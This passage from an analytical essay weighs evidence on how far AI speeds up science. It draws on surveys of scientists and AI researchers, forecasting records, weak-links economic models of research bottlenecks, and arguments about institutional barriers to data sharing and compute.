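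Agents can also use specialized models as tools. Where data is scarce, built-in knowledge still gives models an advantage. Jumper and colleagues credit AlphaFold's physical and geometric assumptions with making it learn far more efficiently from the limited archive of protein structures. Specialized models also take far less computing power to train. Héloïse Stevance, an Oxford physicist, told The Economist that training an AI supernova detector took 15,000 examples and her laptop.

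IFP accepts that planned datasets have limits. Automation suits experiments that vary known conditions over a known range, but many important discoveries came from a new measuring technique or from someone who followed up an unexpected result. A funder could not have specified in advance the measurements that revealed CRISPR. Still, the agents that found ART were searching sequences that other people had collected for other reasons.

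## What scientists report and what economic models predict

AlphaFold, ART and Claude's protein binders all came from large AI companies, whose limits may differ from those of an ordinary laboratory. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider view by combining about 15 million anonymized exchanges with Google's Gemini models, citation records for more than 2,600 specialized models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists. Google and Google DeepMind produced the study with the MIT FutureTech research group.

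Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and spending most of that time on more research. They used language models mainly for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialized models for predictions and data in their own fields. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model are complements.

A scientist who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week could do about 18 percent more of the same work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it gains a little over five hours, or about 13 percent more work. These gains are much smaller than the jump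 in mathematics in 2026.

About 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, toward stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. These results fit the idea that laboratories can't keep up with the hypotheses AI models propose, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. A bottleneck can also move for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in laboratory funding.

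The study also did not measure whether the waiting hypotheses were any good. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that he suspects many are worth considering, but if most are poor, the backlog does little harm to science. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though most thought it was making research agendas broader and more ambitious.

The study has other limits. Fifteen of its 18 authors work at Google or Google DeepMind. The usage data cover only Gemini, so they miss scientists who prefer Claude or ChatGPT. The survey's participants came from online panels, which probably attract frequent AI users, and they estimated their own time savings. The finding about checking is more credible than the time savings because it doesn't make Google's product look better. But Google DeepMind may have expected it, because its *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026),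 based on interviews with ten of its own staff, had already called validation the new bottleneck.

Good measurements of AI's effect on discoveries themselves are scarce. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, appeared to provide one for materials research, but MIT later announced that it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI reported that 97.6 percent of 250 respondents expected AI to make an important discovery in their field happen sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this is a forecast about a hypothetical discovery.

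### What AI researchers expected

Scientists can report what holds up their own work, but AI researchers are better placed to judge whether present AI methods can go much further. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 percent of the 475 respondents to a survey for AAAI (2025), a scholarly society for AI research, thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19 percent worked in companies. According to The Decoder, the gaps that the society's panel of experts saw in the AI systems of the time included weak long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously, and poor causal reasoning.

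The closest follow-up is a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. The drop from 76 to 52 percent may mean the summer's proofs changed some minds. But the two surveys asked different questions of different people, and with 103 respondents the margin of error is about ten points.

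AGI is also the wrong target for a question about discovery. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and that result doesn't depend on whether people consider the model generally intelligent. Someone could reasonably believe that present methods will produce many theorems but not AGI.

Two surveys asked more directly what limits progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports one of them, a poll of twelve members of its own team before an experiment with AI research agents. Seven expected that if the agents failed to write a good paper, the cause would be a lack of creativity and judgment, while one expected it to be execution. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 10 percent or less to 95 percent.

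*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Cheaper computing came out as the most important, ahead of researchers' effort, training data, funding and algorithms. The comparison favors computing, however, because the question halved the fall in its cost on a logarithmic scale. If the cost had fallen a hundredfold, participants had to imagine a tenfold fall, while for data they only had to imagine half the effort.

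The same survey gives the best check on how well such opinions predict events. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and participants gave at least even odds within ten years for all but six. Five of the six were research tasks, such as writing a publishable machine-learning paper, and the other was wiring a house. One of the research tasks was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The chart of forecasts puts even odds for this task after 2047, the date by which participants gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. Staff had steered those agents, but a month later a single prompt was usually enough to solve other long-standing problems.

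A later panel of AI experts made better forecasts but still underestimated the speed of progress. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in 2025 the most optimistic quarter of these experts put the chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81 percent, and the most skeptical quarter put it at 30 percent. This happened about a year later. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

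Researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything have also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But experts' forecasts haven't always been too late. By 2023, the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had moved later. The clearest misses are in mathematics and software, where answers are easy to check. The same panel's forecasts for AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 range from 10 to 50 percent, and are still a long way from being tested.

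### When the slowest stage governs

Surveys can locate a bottleneck, but estimating how much it slows research requires a model. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, a book chapter with the same title as the Google study, divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. For example, a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein picks a promising family of molecules in the idea stage, chooses particular candidates in the design stage, and then tests whether they bind. The model multiplies the productivity of the four stages to get overall scientific productivity.

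Agrawal and colleagues treat the idea stage as a search through combinations of existing ideas. Thirty ideas can combine in 2^30 − 1 ways, more than a billion, so somebody has to judge which few to examine. In March 2026, they assumed that such judgment would stay hard for AI for about ten years. Two months later, OpenAI's model connected the unit distance problem with algebraic number theory. Finding that connection is exactly this kind of search, so the assumption already looks doubtful for mathematics.

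In a model that multiplies the stages' productivities, if AI makes design ten times as productive, the whole process becomes ten times as productive, however long the tests take. The slowest stage limits the overall speedup when the stages' times add up instead. Suppose a project takes 50 weeks, with 20 spent on reading, analysis and design and 30 on experiments. If AI does the first 40 percent ten times as fast, that part takes 2 weeks and the project takes 32. The project is then 50/32 = 1.56 times as fast, which matches Duraisamy's formula. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 50/30, or 1.67.

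It also becomes much clearer that the experiments are the limiting factor. Before AI, running the experiments 10 percent faster would have saved 2.7 weeks, and doing the desk work 10 percent faster would have saved 1.8 weeks. Afterward, the same speedup would still save 2.7 weeks on the experiments but only about a day on the desk work.

Economists call this a "weak links" model. Agrawal and colleagues cite a version by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation raises economic output only 4 percent above its previous path after 20 years, and 19 percent after 40. Jones also calculated that automating all cognitive labor, about a third of the economy, would raise output by just 50 percent even if the machines were infinitely fast. The project formula gives the same answer, 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. These results are for the whole economy, and the gains in science could be larger or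 smaller.

Discovery has features of both models, because the times of the stages add up but their chances of success multiply. If the AI in the 50-week project also doubled the experiments' chance of success, the team would make 1.56 × 2 = 3.1 times as many discoveries a year. The ceiling of 1.67 applies only to AI that speeds up the work without choosing better hypotheses. How far AI can speed up laboratory science therefore depends heavily on whether its hypotheses are better than the ones scientists would have tested anyway, which the Google survey didn't measure.

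### More researchers

The economics blogger Noah Smith expects much larger gains. In his post on a golden age of science, he claims that scientists are the most important input into science and that their number used to be limited. A country can send more people to graduate school, but the most able people tend to go into research first. Smith cites a 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of US research lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53 percent. A company can run more copies of an AI model without lowering their average ability. The copies don't need decades of training, and they can work on many questions at once.

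This is a good description of mathematics, where OpenAI could set a model to work on thousands of problems. In a laboratory science, a thousand extra researchers who share the same instruments will mostly be waiting to use them. Smith says AI will nearly eliminate the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it, but he also says that delay is typically short. Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. Saving that year would have been useful, but it wouldn't have produced the data any sooner.

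Extra researchers might also shorten the experiments by designing better ones or inventing new instruments. Economists disagree about how far researchers can replace experiments in AI research, and their estimates depend on how they count experiments. Closed-loop laboratories could also help, but the Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that they can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Smith accepts that some essential task may still need people. He thinks the most likely one is long-term conceptual thinking, though he would bet against it needing people for much longer.

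### Institutions as the constraint

Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that the main barriers are social and institutional. Universities reward a new model more than a good dataset, even though most models are soon obsolete and a dataset can stay useful for decades. Researchers keep data in incompatible formats, and funders don't require them to standardize. In one cancer project, people spent 329.5 hours over six months reconciling nine files from an imaging archive and found only 41 fields shared by three or more files.

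Access to computing is also very uneven. Channing and Ghosh cite a *Nature* survey in which only 10 percent of scientists had state-of-the-art hardware, and an estimate that 5 percent of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex tasks. So a shortage of compute can hold back most researchers even when it doesn't hold back OpenAI.

Both authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, which gives it an interest in shared infrastructure. Their paper predates the 2026 proofs, and its dismissal of autonomous "AI scientists" as a myth has held up poorly in mathematics. Universities and journals changed little between 2023 and 2026, while the models went from proving no notable theorems to proving hundreds, so institutions can't have been the main obstacle in mathematics.

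Channing and Ghosh's argument is stronger in the laboratory sciences, but it mostly explains why data is scarce. They also credit the contest that AlphaFold won with making its breakthrough possible, though the losing teams entered the same contest and had the same archive.

Whether faster work leads to faster science may also depend on institutions. *Could AI slow science?* argues that a tool can benefit every scientist who adopts it without benefiting science as a whole, and compares AI to the printing press, which the Catholic Church welcomed to strengthen its authority. The survey gives a possible mechanism. If AI makes safe projects quicker and careers depend on the number of papers, each scientist gains by doing more safe projects, and fewer people attempt risky ones.

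Some of these barriers look easier to remove than they did in 2025. Agents can probably do much of the work of reconciling nine files, replacing scarce, painstaking labor with modest spending on compute. But they can't reconcile data that a laboratory won't share, and better models don't give laboratories a reason to share their data.
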